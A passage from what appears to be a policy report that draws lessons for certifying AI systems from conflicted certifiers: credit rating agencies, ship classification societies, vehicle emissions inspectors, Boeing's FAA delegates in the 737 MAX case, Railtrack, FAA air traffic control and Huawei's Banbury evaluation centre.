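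Reputation also protected bond buyers more than it is likely to protect users of AI. A default is public and has a date, and everyone knows which bank sold the bond. The Depression tested the bonds of the 1920s severely within a few years. But when an AI system gives a patient too low a priority, the patient may never find out.

The banks' record is therefore decent evidence about an operator that certifies network software for other large operators, because those buyers can test the software themselves, see the certifier's stake and buy something else. The record is poor evidence about a national operator or a government authority whose certificates protect the public, because buyers there have no alternative and failures are hidden, which removes most of what kept the banks honest.

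### Settlements and reforms

Lawsuits sometimes show what people inside a rating agency were thinking, which statistical studies can't do. Efing and Hau quote a July 2004 memorandum that the US Justice Department cited in its case against S&P. The memorandum gave "client value managers", who looked after commercial relationships, a role in discussions of rating criteria. This is a useful warning for AI certification schemes because it concerns the criteria rather than the result for any one client.

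In February 2015 S&P agreed to pay $1.375 billion to settle with the Justice Department, 19 states and the District of Columbia. In an agreed statement of facts, it acknowledged that business concerns had affected decisions about its rating models. In January 2017 Moody's agreed to pay almost $864 million to the department, 21 states and the District of Columbia. It acknowledged using a more lenient standard for some products than the one it had published, without telling the public. Neither agency admitted breaking the law and no court decided either case, so the acknowledged facts are better evidence than the size of the payments.

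After the reforms that followed the 2008 financial crisis, issuers still paid for most ratings. The Dodd–Frank Act of 2010 required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to examine rating agencies annually and required federal agencies to remove references to ratings from their own rules, which reduced the number of buyers who had to use ratings. SEC rules adopted in 2014 bar anyone involved in an agency's sales or marketing from taking part in its ratings. The SEC also studied but did not adopt a system for assigning agencies to structured deals, the reform most similar to the random assignment of auditors in Gujarat.

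Ownership got less attention. SEC examiners reported in 2011 that two of the larger agencies had no specific policy for rating issuers that might be significant shareholders of the agency. Rules the European Union adopted in 2013 prohibit an agency from rating a company if the same investor owns at least 10% of both, and require disclosure starting at 5%. If the 10% rule applied to AI certificates, it would stop a state-owned certifier from assessing Mauritius Telecom. But the rule would not have stopped Moody's from rating Davis's companies, because Davis held only 6.9% of Moody's.

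The newest evidence concerns sustainability ratings, which these reforms did not cover, and includes findings that Tang and colleagues published in 2025. An EU regulation that began to apply in July 2026 bars ESG raters from issuing credit ratings within the same legal entity. The raters that Moody's and S&P bought were subsidiaries, so this rule alone would not have prevented the pattern that Li, Lou and Zhang found.

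A dispute in 2026 suggests that investors' fees can distort ratings too. MIT Sloan (2026) described a working paper in which researchers reconstructed MSCI's ESG scores and concluded that its committees had overruled some of the changes indicated by its method, possibly to spare investors the cost of reshuffling their portfolios. MSCI (2026) rejected this, saying the researchers had reconstructed its method incompletely and misunderstood its incentives. Without MSCI's internal records, outsiders can't easily tell whether its committees were correcting the model's mistakes or protecting customers. The agency that Griffin and Tang studied also overruled its model, and only a wave of downgrades showed that its adjustments had made the ratings worse.

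## Ship classification societies and vehicle emissions inspectors

Inflated credit ratings were discovered only when the debt went bad. A bad ship certificate can be discovered much sooner, because a government inspector with no stake in it may board the ship at its next port. Shipping therefore has a public count of the serious faults each certifier should have caught, which most certification lacks. Vehicle emissions testing has no such count, but researchers have data on tens of millions of tests.

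### Who appoints, pays and sues a classification society

A classification society is a private body that writes technical rules for ships' hulls and machinery, surveys ships against them, and issues class certificates to those that comply. Lloyd's Register, DNV, the American Bureau of Shipping (ABS) and Italy's RINA are among the largest. Insurers, charterers and lenders want to see a class certificate, so a ship without one is hard to operate commercially. Several societies, or companies in the same group, also sell advice to the industry.

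Classification societies also work for governments. A ship's flag state, the country where it is registered, has a legal duty to ensure that the ship is safe, as the law firm Studio Legale VILDE explains. Many flag states authorise societies to inspect ships on their behalf and issue the "statutory" certificates that safety treaties require.

The shipowner normally chooses the society and pays it for both jobs. This creates the same conflict of interest as issuer-pays credit ratings. The flag state may not correct it, because it earns registration fees from the same owner, who can move the ship to another flag.

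A shipowner can sue the classification society under their contract, which usually limits the damages. Passengers, cargo owners and polluted coastal states have no contract with the society, so they first have to persuade a court that it owed them a duty of care. Britain's highest court rejected such a claim by cargo owners in 1995.

### The Erika and the Prestige

In December 1999 the tanker Erika broke in two off Brittany and spilled about 20,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil. The classification society RINA had classed the 24-year-old ship since 1998, when it took over from Bureau Veritas. In 2008 a French criminal court convicted RINA of causing pollution, along with the oil company Total and the people behind the ship's ownership and management. The court found that RINA had renewed the class certificate after an inspection that fell short of professional standards. France's highest court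 upheld the conviction in 2012. The offence was carelessness, so the conviction doesn't establish whether the owner's fee influenced RINA.

The Prestige, a 26-year-old tanker classed by ABS, broke up off north-west Spain in November 2002 and caused an even larger spill. Spain sued ABS in New York and lost. In 2012 a federal appeals court ruled that Spain had too little evidence that ABS had been reckless. Recklessness is much harder to prove than carelessness, so the ruling doesn't show that ABS had surveyed the ship well.

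Both disputes took about a decade or more to reach those rulings. By then, many managers who might have feared a lawsuit had presumably left their jobs, which is Langenbucher's point about employees who expect to leave.

The EU tightened its rules on societies after the Erika sank and replaced them in 2009 with Regulation 391/2009 and a companion directive. The European Commission decides which societies may do statutory work for member states. It assesses them at least every two years and can fine them or withdraw their recognition. Shipowners, shipbuilders and commercial ship operators may not control a recognised society. The society may not depend heavily on one company for its revenue, or work on a ship if it has business, personal or family links with the owner.

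The regulation also makes it harder for shipowners to escape a strict society by switching. The old society must hand over the ship's full history, and the new one may not issue certificates until the owner has dealt with overdue surveys and repairs. A similar rule would be useful for AI, where a supplier that fails one certifier's tests can usually approach another without mentioning the failure. Under the EU rules, shipowners still choose and pay the society. But the ban on control by ship operators is stricter than anything in ISO/IEC 17065, and an equivalent rule for AI would exclude a certifier owned by a network operator.

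### Immunity for work done on a state's behalf

RINA was also involved in a 2020 ruling on whether a society can share its client government's immunity from lawsuits. The Panamanian-registered ferry Al-Salam Boccaccio 98 sank in the Red Sea in 2006, killing more than 1,000 people. As Agence Europe's *Italian companies which certified a sinking Panamanian vessel* reports, survivors and victims' families sued the RINA companies in Genoa. RINA argued that an Italian court could not hear the case because the companies had been exercising Panama's sovereign powers.

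The Court of Justice of the European Union disagreed. It held in *The victims of the sinking of a vessel* (2020) that a society can claim immunity only where it exercises the public powers of the state. RINA had checked the ship against requirements set by others, under a private contract and for a fee. The Court was deciding where the victims could sue and didn't rule on whether RINA was at fault.

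A private company that certifies AI for a foreign government would probably face the same test in an EU court. SDAIA would have a better claim to immunity because it is a government authority that both writes and applies the criteria. Lawsuits abroad are therefore likely to do less to keep a state certifier honest than a private one.

### What port inspectors find

Most European coastal countries and Canada belong to the Paris MoU, an agreement to inspect foreign ships in their ports. Inspectors can detain a ship with serious faults until the owner fixes them. The Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) records 688 detentions from 16,474 inspections in 2025, a rate of 4.18%.

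Inspectors then use Paris MoU's *Criteria for Responsibility Assessment of Recognised Organisations (ROs)* to decide whether a classification society shares the blame. Serious corrosion or cracking counts against the society unless it clearly developed after the society's last survey. Faulty equipment counts if that survey took place less than 90 days before the inspection, or if the fault clearly existed at the time of the survey. Accidental damage and probable theft don't count. In 2025 inspectors attributed detentions to societies in 0.43% of inspections on average.

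The Paris MoU rates each society's performance as high, medium or low over three years. Its formula, which Paris MoU's *Explanatory note* (2026) sets out for flag states, allows for bad luck. For N inspections and an allowable detention rate p, which is 2% for societies, a society rates low if its detentions exceed:

Np + 0.5 + 1.645 × √(Np(1 − p))

The Bulgarian Register of Shipping had 273 inspections from 2023 to 2025, so its limit was 5.46 + 0.5 + 3.81, or about 9.8. Inspectors attributed 11 detentions to it, which is above the limit, so it rated low. A similar formula with minus signs gives the limit for a high rating. Of the 32 entries on the list, 11 rated high, 18 medium and three low. The table shows some of them.

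| Society | Inspections, 2023–2025 | Detentions attributed to it | Rate | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Bureau of Shipping | 6,270 | 5 | 0.08% | High |
| DNV | 18,350 | 26 | 0.14% | High |
| China Classification Society | 1,360 | 4 | 0.29% | High |
| RINA | 6,878 | 25 | 0.36% | High |
| Polish Register of Shipping | 559 | 3 | 0.54% | High |
| Phoenix Register of Shipping | 700 | 8 | 1.14% | Medium |
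| Bulgarian Register of Shipping | 273 | 11 | 4.03% | Low |

The Bulgarian Register's rate is about 50 times that of ABS. Shipowners pay both societies, so the fee conflict alone can't explain the gap. Some of it probably comes from the ships, because owners of badly kept ships have the most reason to look for a lenient society, much as dubious websites were drawn to TRUSTe's seal. Inspectors also choose ships by risk, so the ones they board are not a random sample. The tables don't follow ships that change society, so they can't be used to distinguish a lenient society from one whose customers keep their ships badly.

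The Paris MoU gives shipowners a reason to want a stricter society. A society's rating affects the risk profile of every ship it certifies, and riskier ships are likely to get more attention from inspectors. An owner who picks a society with a poor record may save on repairs but lose time in port. This incentive may explain why so many societies have such low detention rates even though they depend on owners' fees. None of the AI schemes described earlier has anything similar.

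The ratings are generous, because the allowable rate of 2% is nearly five times the 2025 average. Phoenix was rated medium even though its rate was more than double that average. The Paris MoU reports that serious faults attributed to societies have remained elevated but have not yet affected the ratings.

This will change in July 2027. According to Paris MoU's *Information on new RO performance calculation*, a society will be rated high only if its detention rate is below average, and low if the rate is at least twice the average. Inspectors will link each serious defect to the certificate that covers it, and the defect will count against whoever issued or endorsed that certificate. They will no longer judge whether the society was at fault. This leaves less to dispute, but a society will also be blamed for some defects that arose after it left the ship.

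### Societies that belong to a state

China's transport ministry controls the China Classification Society, which classes ships for the state-owned group COSCO. This is similar to a state AI certifier assessing state companies. The society's detention rate of 0.29% is better than average, and the state-owned Polish Register's is only slightly worse. The Russian Maritime Register of Shipping, another state body, had no detentions, but Paris MoU's *Performance list* (2025) shows that it had only 146 inspections, down from 476 in the previous three-year period.

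These figures are mildly reassuring about the general quality of state-linked societies, but they don't show whether the societies favour state-owned ships, because they combine those ships with all others. They also cover only ships that visit Paris MoU ports, where a lenient certificate is likely to embarrass the society. A state ferry that never leaves home waters would be a harder test of the society's independence.

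The studies of Moody's and KLD suggest a better comparison. A researcher could check whether the state-owned ships that the Chinese society classes are detained more often than the private ones, after allowing for age and type, and whether the same gap appears at a society with no link to China. The Paris MoU offers its inspection results as a bulk download, so the main work would be tracing each ship's owner.

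### The Sewol

In shipping, the closest case to a trade association checking its own members is that of the South Korean ferry Sewol, which capsized on 16 April 2014, killing 304 people, most of them pupils on a school trip. The government had left pre-departure safety checks to the Korea Shipping Association, whose members included ferry operators.

Investigators found that the Sewol was carrying more than twice its permitted cargo, that the cargo was poorly secured, and that the ferry had too little ballast water to keep it stable. The association's inspector had let it sail without properly checking the load. The conflict of interest was serious because the operator earned more by carrying extra cargo, and delaying ferries would have cost the association's members money.

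Other bodies without that conflict failed too. The coast guard was responsible for supervising the association's inspectors. The Korean Register, a classification society, had approved a refit that made the ferry less stable, on condition that it carry less cargo and more ballast. The operator ignored the condition, and nobody at the quay enforced it. One disaster with so many failures can't show how much the association's membership contributed, especially without a similar ferry under an independent inspector for comparison.

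In 2015 Korea moved the checks to a public ship-safety agency, now part of the Korea Maritime Transportation Safety Authority. The case for this structural separation doesn't depend on proving that the conflict of interest caused the ferry to sink, because the association's members had an obvious interest in quick departures and a public agency could do the same job.

AI certificates also tend to have conditions, such as a limit on use or required human review. If TM Forum certified an operator's governance and then relied on its members to confirm that the operator met the conditions, it would be in much the same position as the Korean association.

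### Emissions tests and customers who can leave

Vehicle testing offers far more cases than shipwrecks do. In New York State, private garages and dealers do most emissions tests. The state sets the price, at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so they cannot offer discounts, but they can attract drivers by passing their cars. A driver may spend over $2,000 a year on servicing and repairs, and one whose car fails is 11% less likely to return to that station the next year. Hubbard found a similar pattern in California, where drivers were 30% more likely to return to a station that had passed their car.

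In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) analysed 28 million emissions tests at 11,423 New York stations from 2007 to 2010. On average, 93% of vehicles passed. Each extra station within 0.2 miles of a given station raised its pass rate by 0.07 to 0.09 percentage points, or roughly one extra pass for every 100 cars that should have failed.

The effect is small, but its pattern suggests cheating. The test reads a car's on-board computer. A mechanic can erase the fault codes, but the car must then be driven for a while before the computer completes its self-checks. Cars from the 2000 model year or earlier could pass with two self-checks incomplete, while newer cars were allowed only one, so erasing the codes to pass was easier with older cars. Each extra rival raised the pass rate of older cars by about 0.25 percentage points and had almost no effect on newer ones.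 If the effect came from differences between neighbourhoods rather than cheating, it would probably not stop at the 2001 model year.

New stations, which had few regular customers, responded to competition about four times as strongly as established ones. Owners of luxury cars, who were less likely to shop around, got no extra leniency. This happened even though the state inspected or covertly tested every station at least once in 2010 and revoked 66 licences that year.

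Tighter limits don't necessarily solve the problem. Pierce and Snyder found in *Discretion and manipulation by experts* that when a state lowered its emissions limits, more than half of the vehicles newly at risk of failing passed immediately, too soon for genuine repairs to explain it.

### Stations that tested their own vehicles

One result from New York suggests that people aren't always lenient towards themselves. Bennett and colleagues identified 442 "fleet" stations, which city governments, universities, utilities and other companies ran for their own vehicles, including 95 run by the telephone company Verizon. Where no other station was nearby, fleet stations had a pass rate 4.3 percentage points lower than public ones, after allowing for make, model, age and mileage. They also didn't become more lenient when more stations were nearby.

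A fleet station has no customer to lose. It can usually repair a failed van in the same garage, and its owner wants the van to work. The cost of replacing or fixing its own system (S in the earlier model) is therefore small. This means the fleet result applies best to AI that an operator can fix cheaply.

Fleet vans may also have been in worse condition, since mileage doesn't reflect the wear from city driving and constant idling. The stations did only about 0.5% of all tests, and Bennett and colleagues used them as a comparison group without trying to explain their strictness. The result is still evidence that a deployer can judge its own equipment strictly, though it doesn't show how strictly Verizon would have tested a competitor's vans.

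An inspector's other businesses can also make it more or less lenient. In *The Role of Organizational Scope and Governance in Strengthening Private Monitoring*, Pierce and Toffel (2013) analysed millions of emissions tests in one state and found that certain product combinations and forms of governance reduced the temptation to be lenient. They point to differences in reputation, customer loyalty, internal monitoring and how much a government penalty would hurt the business. A company with a valuable brand may lose more from a scandal than a small garage.

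The wider evidence on selling other services to the same client is less favourable. In *The Integrity of Private Third-Party Compliance Monitoring*, Short and Toffel reviewed studies of auditors in several fields and found that monitors were more lenient when they could sell the client something else. Monitors were also more lenient when they had long relationships with clients, were paid directly by them, faced more competition or were poorly trained. Both findings apply to Accenture's work with TM Forum, since Accenture has a valuable brand and sells services to likely applicants.

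### From one inspector to two

The small effect in New York may understate how much competition matters. Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026), in *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*, studied Chile, where the government awards local inspection concessions by public tender and about half the markets have a single firm. They used data from more than 15 million inspections of vehicles at least ten years old to see what happened when the government let in another firm.

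The existing firms' pass rate rose by nearly 10 percentage points. For the emissions part of the test, it rose by about 5 points from 90%, so these firms failed about half as many cars on emissions as before. The increase began at least six months before the rival opened, apparently because firms wanted a reputation for easy passes. It was largest where a monopoly ended, and further rivals added little. New York's stations already had plenty of competition, which would explain why one more rival made little difference there.

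Air pollution near the affected markets rose by about 20%. This is stronger evidence of harm than a pass rate, because inspectors don't control the instruments that measure pollution. Barahona and colleagues found no effect on traffic accidents, possibly because drivers who learned of a fault during the test repaired it even though the car had passed.

Sweden tried to design its market to prevent this problem. *Competition Makes Inspectors More Lenient* (Habte and Holm, 2022) examined 22.5 million roadworthiness tests there from 2010 to 2015 and found that competition still made inspectors more lenient, despite heavy regulation.

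These studies support Strausz's theoretical conclusion that honest certification tends towards monopoly, at least where customers want a pass more than an accurate result. But Chile's monopolists inspected other people's cars, and the government could take away their concessions. A national telecoms operator that certified network AI would be a monopolist certifying mostly its own systems. Barahona and colleagues also suggest keeping several inspectors and assigning each customer to one of them, which would suit AI better because no single body would have to hold all the power.

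### Who could reinspect AI

Port inspectors are useful because they have no stake in the certificate, can board a ship without the certifier's permission, and record which certifier issued each certificate. For high-risk AI in the EU, national market surveillance authorities could fill this role, since they can demand documents and order a system off the market. They would also need to publish failures by certifier, as the Paris MoU does. For voluntary certificates, the next operator or hospital to buy the product could report its own acceptance test results to a shared register.

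The register would need a rule like the one on surveys within the past 90 days. Each entry would have to record both the version certified and the version that failed. Otherwise, certifiers could blame failures on later updates.

Having too few inspections would be a problem for years. The Paris MoU lists only societies with at least 60 inspections in three years, and SDAIA's first 40 certificates would not reach that number even if someone reinspected every recipient once. Indian Register of Shipping's *Circular No 23* shows that even a record without detentions can be too short to earn a high rating. The society had 73 inspections and no detentions from 2012 to 2014, but was rated only medium because the formula required fewer than zero detentions for a high rating. Pooling results from several countries would help, as it does for ships.

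Port inspections under the Paris MoU miss substandard ships that pass through its members' waters without calling at a port. Those ships may still be inspected at their next port, but an AI system that an operator builds, certifies and runs inside its own network would get an outside inspection only if a regulator required it or the operator agreed to it.

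## Inquiries into operators and manufacturers with safety approval powers

When an organisation approves its own systems and people die, an official inquiry can obtain evidence that port inspectors never see, such as internal emails, test records and testimony from the people who signed the approvals. Inquiries are therefore the best evidence of how a conflicted certifier works from the inside. They can't give a failure rate, because nobody investigates the approvals that turned out well, and investigators who know the outcome can easily find warning signs. Boeing, the British rail company Railtrack and the US air traffic control service were all investigated after fatal accidents, while a British laboratory owned by Huawei was closely scrutinised although no fatal accident had occurred.

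### Boeing employees who act for the regulator

A manufacturer cannot sell an airliner in the United States until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies that the design meets its safety rules. Certification takes thousands of findings, and the FAA lets large manufacturers make many of them. Boeing had about 1,500 employees in the unit that did this work, and the FAA office that supervised them had about 45 people.

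The certification process has four main steps. Boeing submits plans that list the rules and explain how it will show that the design complies. The FAA decides which findings to make itself and which to leave to Boeing. Boeing's engineers then do the tests and analysis, and for the delegated items, other Boeing employees authorized to act for the FAA review and approve the results. Finally, the FAA issues the certificate. The FAA can take back any delegated item, but it first has to know that the item matters.

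These delegates, officially called authorized representatives, remain on Boeing's payroll, so for the items they approve, Boeing certifies its own work under supervision. The FAA used to appoint individual engineers, who reported to it directly. Under the system Boeing joined in 2009, the company chose its delegates and the FAA dealt mainly with the unit as a whole.

### What the FAA did not know about MCAS

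The 737 MAX was the twelfth new version of an aircraft the FAA first certified in 1967. Its larger engines affected its handling in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which automatically pushed the nose down by moving part of the tail. MCAS relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

A faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing all 346 people on board. The most detailed account of the certification is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Democratic staff wrote it and its language is often harsh, but its main facts come from interviews and Boeing's records.

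| Date | At Boeing | At the FAA |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | In a simulator, a test pilot takes more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and finds the result "catastrophic" | No evidence that Boeing shared this, although at least four delegates knew |
| June 2013 | Staff plan to describe MCAS as an addition to an older system, and a delegate agrees | No evidence that the delegate told the FAA |
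| March 2016 | Managers approve a redesign that gives MCAS more power to move the tail at low speed | Hours later, the FAA lets Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the officials responsible do not know about the redesign |
| June 2016 | After a test flight, a delegate raises concerns about faulty sensor data, and colleagues discount them | The delegate does not pass the concerns on |
| August 2017 | Boeing reports that a warning of disagreement between the two sensors does not work on most of the fleet, and a delegate agrees to delay the fix until 2020 | The delegate does not tell the FAA |

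In its guidance, the FAA assumed pilots would respond to such a failure within four seconds, so the 2012 result should have raised serious doubts about the design. In 2015 a delegate asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, but Boeing kept the single-sensor design. After the 2016 redesign, the company did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if one or more parts failed.

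Boeing's staff wrote in 2013 that calling MCAS a new function might lead to "a greater certification and training impact". Boeing's contract with Southwest Airlines promised a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous model. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on another 191, so that requirement could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million. In the earlier model of a certifier's incentives, this potential loss is part of S, the cost to the certifier of an honest refusal.

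AI suppliers could use the same tactic. A company that adds an autonomous agent to a certified chatbot has a strong incentive to call the change an update, and a certifier with a stake in the product may be just as inclined to agree.

Approvers can make mistakes because they lack information, as well as because they are biased. Boeing's chief project engineer for the MAX told investigators that when he approved the redesign, he did not know that MCAS used a single sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond. He said he had relied on his engineers. Someone with no financial interest in the MAX could have made the same mistake by relying on them in the same way.

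The Department of Transportation Inspector General's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* provides support from outside Congress for the main points. It found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, yet the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. It also found that the FAA's guidance did not adequately address new technology in existing models. An AI certifier could likewise complete every required step and still miss the most dangerous feature if the applicant decides what counts as new.

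### Pressure on the delegates

In November 2016, near the height of the MAX certification work, Boeing surveyed its delegates. Of those who responded, 39% perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. A whistleblower later gave the results to Congress. The survey measured perceptions rather than faulty approvals, but Boeing had no motive to exaggerate the problem.

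Much of the delegates' silence was probably lawful. The House committee's staff acknowledged that delegates who failed to inform the FAA did not always break the agency's rules or guidance, and that Boeing was not required to share the 2012 simulator result. A delegate could therefore follow the rules while keeping a serious doubt inside the company. Any scheme that only checks whether a product meets the listed criteria has this weakness. Internal certifiers also need a duty to report doubts to someone outside their organization, and protection when they do.

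FAA managers had their own reasons to accommodate Boeing. The committee's staff described cases in which managers sided with the company against the agency's own experts, including one about lightning protection on the 787. In a draft survey of FAA safety employees, 43% of respondents thought the agency delegated too much, and 34% named fear of retribution as one reason people did not report safety issues. Moving all the work to the FAA would have ended Boeing's control over the delegates' pay, but not the pressure within the agency to accommodate the company.

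### The case for delegation

The FAA could not easily do all of this work itself. In 2019 its acting head, Dan Elwell, told the Senate that ending delegation would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. He had an interest in defending the system, but the inspector general found in 2021 that the agency was still struggling with limited engineering resources, according to Insurance Journal's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021).

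Manufacturers also know more about their designs. The delegates' questions in 2015 and 2016 are good evidence of this, because the delegates identified the reliance on one sensor and the danger of repeated activation years before either caused a crash. Boeing's internal reviewers had the expertise that supporters of delegation promise, but they failed because they took their concerns to colleagues with a schedule to meet instead of the FAA.

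The wider safety record also counts in delegation's favour. US airlines had no major fatal crash between February 2009 and January 2025, and most of their aircraft came from manufacturers that used delegates. Pilot training, good maintenance and many other things also make flying safe, so the record doesn't show that delegation works well, but it does make it hard to argue that delegation usually ends in disaster.

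### Reform after the crashes

Congress kept delegation but changed its terms in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The FAA must now approve delegates individually and assign its own staff to advise them. Managers may not interfere with delegates' work. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems that move the flight controls without a pilot's command. These provisions directly address what went wrong with MCAS, but disclosure still depends on the manufacturer recognising a danger and admitting it.

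The law also created an expert panel, which reported in February 2024, weeks after a piece of the fuselage blew off a 737 MAX in flight. The panel found that Boeing's reorganisation of its unit had reduced the opportunities for retaliation against delegates, but that managers could still retaliate through decisions about pay and layoffs. Internal separation had therefore reduced the problem but not solved it, even under unusually close scrutiny more than five years after the first crash.

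Even after a design is approved, someone has to certify that each finished aircraft matches it and is safe to fly. The FAA took this job back from Boeing for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In May 2025 it renewed Boeing's wider delegated authority for three years, and that September it let Boeing resume certifying some individual aircraft. Boeing and FAA inspectors would issue the certificates in alternate weeks.

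This arrangement could produce better evidence than any inquiry. If aircraft reach the final check in an FAA week or a Boeing week roughly at random, the FAA can compare how many faults each side finds. A persistent gap would show how much stricter or more careful one side is, provided Boeing does not schedule difficult aircraft for its own weeks. An AI regulator could do the same by handling a random share of a deployer's certifications itself.

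### Railtrack's two roles

After the break-up of the state-owned British Rail in 1994, Railtrack owned Britain's tracks and signals and charged train companies for using them. It also wrote the safety standards for the network. Before a train company could run trains, Railtrack had to accept the company's "safety case", a document explaining how the company would control risks. The government's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), was responsible for accepting Railtrack's own safety case but not those of the train companies.

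Railtrack kept this work in a safety and standards directorate. The EU's highest court had rejected this form of internal separation in 1993 for the approval of telephone equipment. Railtrack didn't compete with the train companies, but they were its customers. Its standards could also shift costs from the track to the trains, much as an operator writing AI criteria could leave suppliers to pay for safeguards it would otherwise have to provide itself.

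On 5 October 1999 a Thames Trains service passed a red signal at Ladbroke Grove in west London and hit an express, killing 31 people. Drivers had passed the same signal at red eight times in about six years. Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry and published its report in two parts in 2001. He found "a lamentable failure" by Railtrack to respond to two earlier cases of trains passing red signals, according to The Independent. He also found that Railtrack did not appreciate how far faults in its own infrastructure could contribute to such incidents.

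The second finding is especially relevant to a certifier that also deploys AI. When a train passes a red signal, the cause may be a careless driver or a signal that is hard to see. Railtrack owned the signals and also judged train companies' safety arrangements, so it had an interest in blaming the driver. The inquiry did not need to establish deliberate bias. The failure may have been mostly confusion, since Cullen found that too many groups within Railtrack were dealing with similar issues. An operator that certifies a supplier's AI could make a similar mistake by blaming the model for a fault in its own network, or its network for a fault in the model.

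The inquiry also criticised Thames Trains' training of the driver, who had qualified only two weeks before the crash. Railtrack had accepted the company's safety case, but its review evidently did not ensure that the training was good enough. The HSE's railway inspectors also failed to press hard enough for action on the signal. As with the coast guard in the Sewol disaster, oversight by an outside body without the operator's commercial interest was not enough to prevent the accident.

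At the end of 2000, before Cullen had finished his inquiry, the HSE took over the acceptance of train companies' safety cases, and Railtrack moved its standards work into a subsidiary called Railway Safety. Cullen did not think a subsidiary was independent enough and recommended an industry safety body outside Railtrack's control. The government immediately accepted all 74 recommendations in the second part of his report, according to Railway Gazette's *Safety regulation to be expanded*.

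The Rail Safety and Standards Board took over the standards in 2003, and a separate state body began investigating accidents in 2005. The HSE's railway duties passed to the rail regulator in 2006. This structural separation did not remove the industry's influence. Like TM Forum, the standards board is a members' organisation, and its members include train companies and Railtrack's successor, Network Rail. But no single member owns the board, and a public regulator decides whether each company may operate.

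It is hard to tell how much the separation improved safety. Fatal train crashes became less common, but by the end of 2003 the industry had also installed equipment that automatically brakes many trains approaching or passing a red signal. That equipment probably did more to prevent another crash like Ladbroke Grove than the new standards body.

### The regulator that runs air traffic control

Like SDAIA, the FAA is both a regulator and an operator. It regulates aviation safety and runs the US air traffic control service. Its conflict comes from the consequences of its own safety findings rather than from fees. If its safety staff find that an air route is dangerous, the agency has to admit a mistake, change its procedures and perhaps reduce flights at a busy airport.

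The FAA tried to address this by putting air traffic control in its own branch in 2004. In 2005, it created an office in its safety branch to oversee air traffic control. Both branches still answer to the head of the FAA.

Many other countries have moved air traffic control out of the regulator. New Zealand did so in 1987 and Canada in 1996, when it transferred the service to a non-profit company that the transport ministry regulates. In 2005 the US Government Accountability Office reviewed New Zealand, Canada, Australia, Britain and Germany. The available data suggested that safety had stayed the same or improved after the changes, but there were few comparable figures from before them.

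This is reasonable evidence that separation did not make flying more dangerous, but much weaker evidence that it made flying safer. The countries usually changed the service's funding and management at the same time, and better radar and collision warnings were reducing accidents everywhere. Mid-air collisions are also so rare that five countries could go many years without one under either system.

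An air traffic control provider can also fail badly when its regulator is a separate organisation. In July 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing 71 people, while a Swiss company was controlling the airspace. Investigators found that the company's managers had tolerated a practice in which one controller worked alone at night while a colleague rested, and the regulator had not stopped it.

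The United States went almost 16 years without a major airline crash while the FAA held both roles. That period ended on 29 January 2025, when an Army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people.

### What investigators found in Washington

In *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents independently of the FAA, blamed failures in airspace design, safety oversight and risk management at both the FAA and the Army. The FAA had placed a helicopter route close to the path of aircraft landing at the airport, with no safeguards to keep the two apart. Malay Mail (2026) reported that the FAA had also failed to review the data and act on recommendations to move the helicopters.

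The FAA had data on more than 15,200 separation incidents near the airport since 2021, according to the Washington Examiner's *NTSB*. Most were not near misses, but the NTSB counted 85 times when aircraft came within 1,500 feet of each other horizontally and 200 feet vertically. Michael Graham, an NTSB board member, said he was amazed at how much data the FAA's air traffic organisation had and how little it seemed to do with it.

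The board heard that some staff feared retaliation for reporting problems and that managers often discouraged reports because they "made the facility look bad". This is close to the own-use conflict in its simplest form, because a safety report about their own tower reflected on the managers, who lost nothing personally if an airline failed an inspection.

The collision also had causes that have little to do with who regulates whom. Axios' *D.C. helicopter, jet collision fueled by array of failures, NTSB say* (2026) mentions controllers' overreliance on visual separation, in which pilots avoid other aircraft by watching for them. In testimony on the final report, the NTSB (2026) also cited the limits of the warning systems on both aircraft and shortcomings in the Army's safety processes. The Army, which was not regulating its own air traffic service, also failed to share and analyse data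 about the risk.

The NTSB's recommendations cover helicopter routes, air traffic procedures, safety management, data sharing and collision-avoidance technology, but not moving air traffic control out of the FAA. The findings are a good argument for giving someone outside the air traffic service access to its incident data and the power to demand a response. They are weaker evidence that a separate company would have moved the helicopter route, since it too could have ignored the data if nobody outside was checking it.

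Railtrack and the FAA were each slow to act on repeated warnings about something they ran themselves. Two cases chosen because they ended in disaster can't show that this is typical, but they suggest that an auditor with limited time should start with incident reports about a dual-role AI certifier's own systems.

### Huawei's laboratory in Banbury

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) tests the security of Huawei equipment used in British telephone networks. It opened in Banbury in November 2010, five years after BT signed a major contract with Huawei. Huawei owns the centre, pays for it and employs its staff. The British government wanted the centre because a deliberate or accidental weakness in the equipment could let an attacker spy on the networks or shut them down.

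Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, in *Foreign involvement in the Critical National Infrastructure* (2013), objected to Huawei "effectively policing themselves". The committee had at first assumed that GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, ran the centre. It found that Huawei did not begin releasing the code the centre needed until March 2012, and that only three of the five British operators using Huawei products used the centre. The committee recommended that GCHQ employ the centre's staff.

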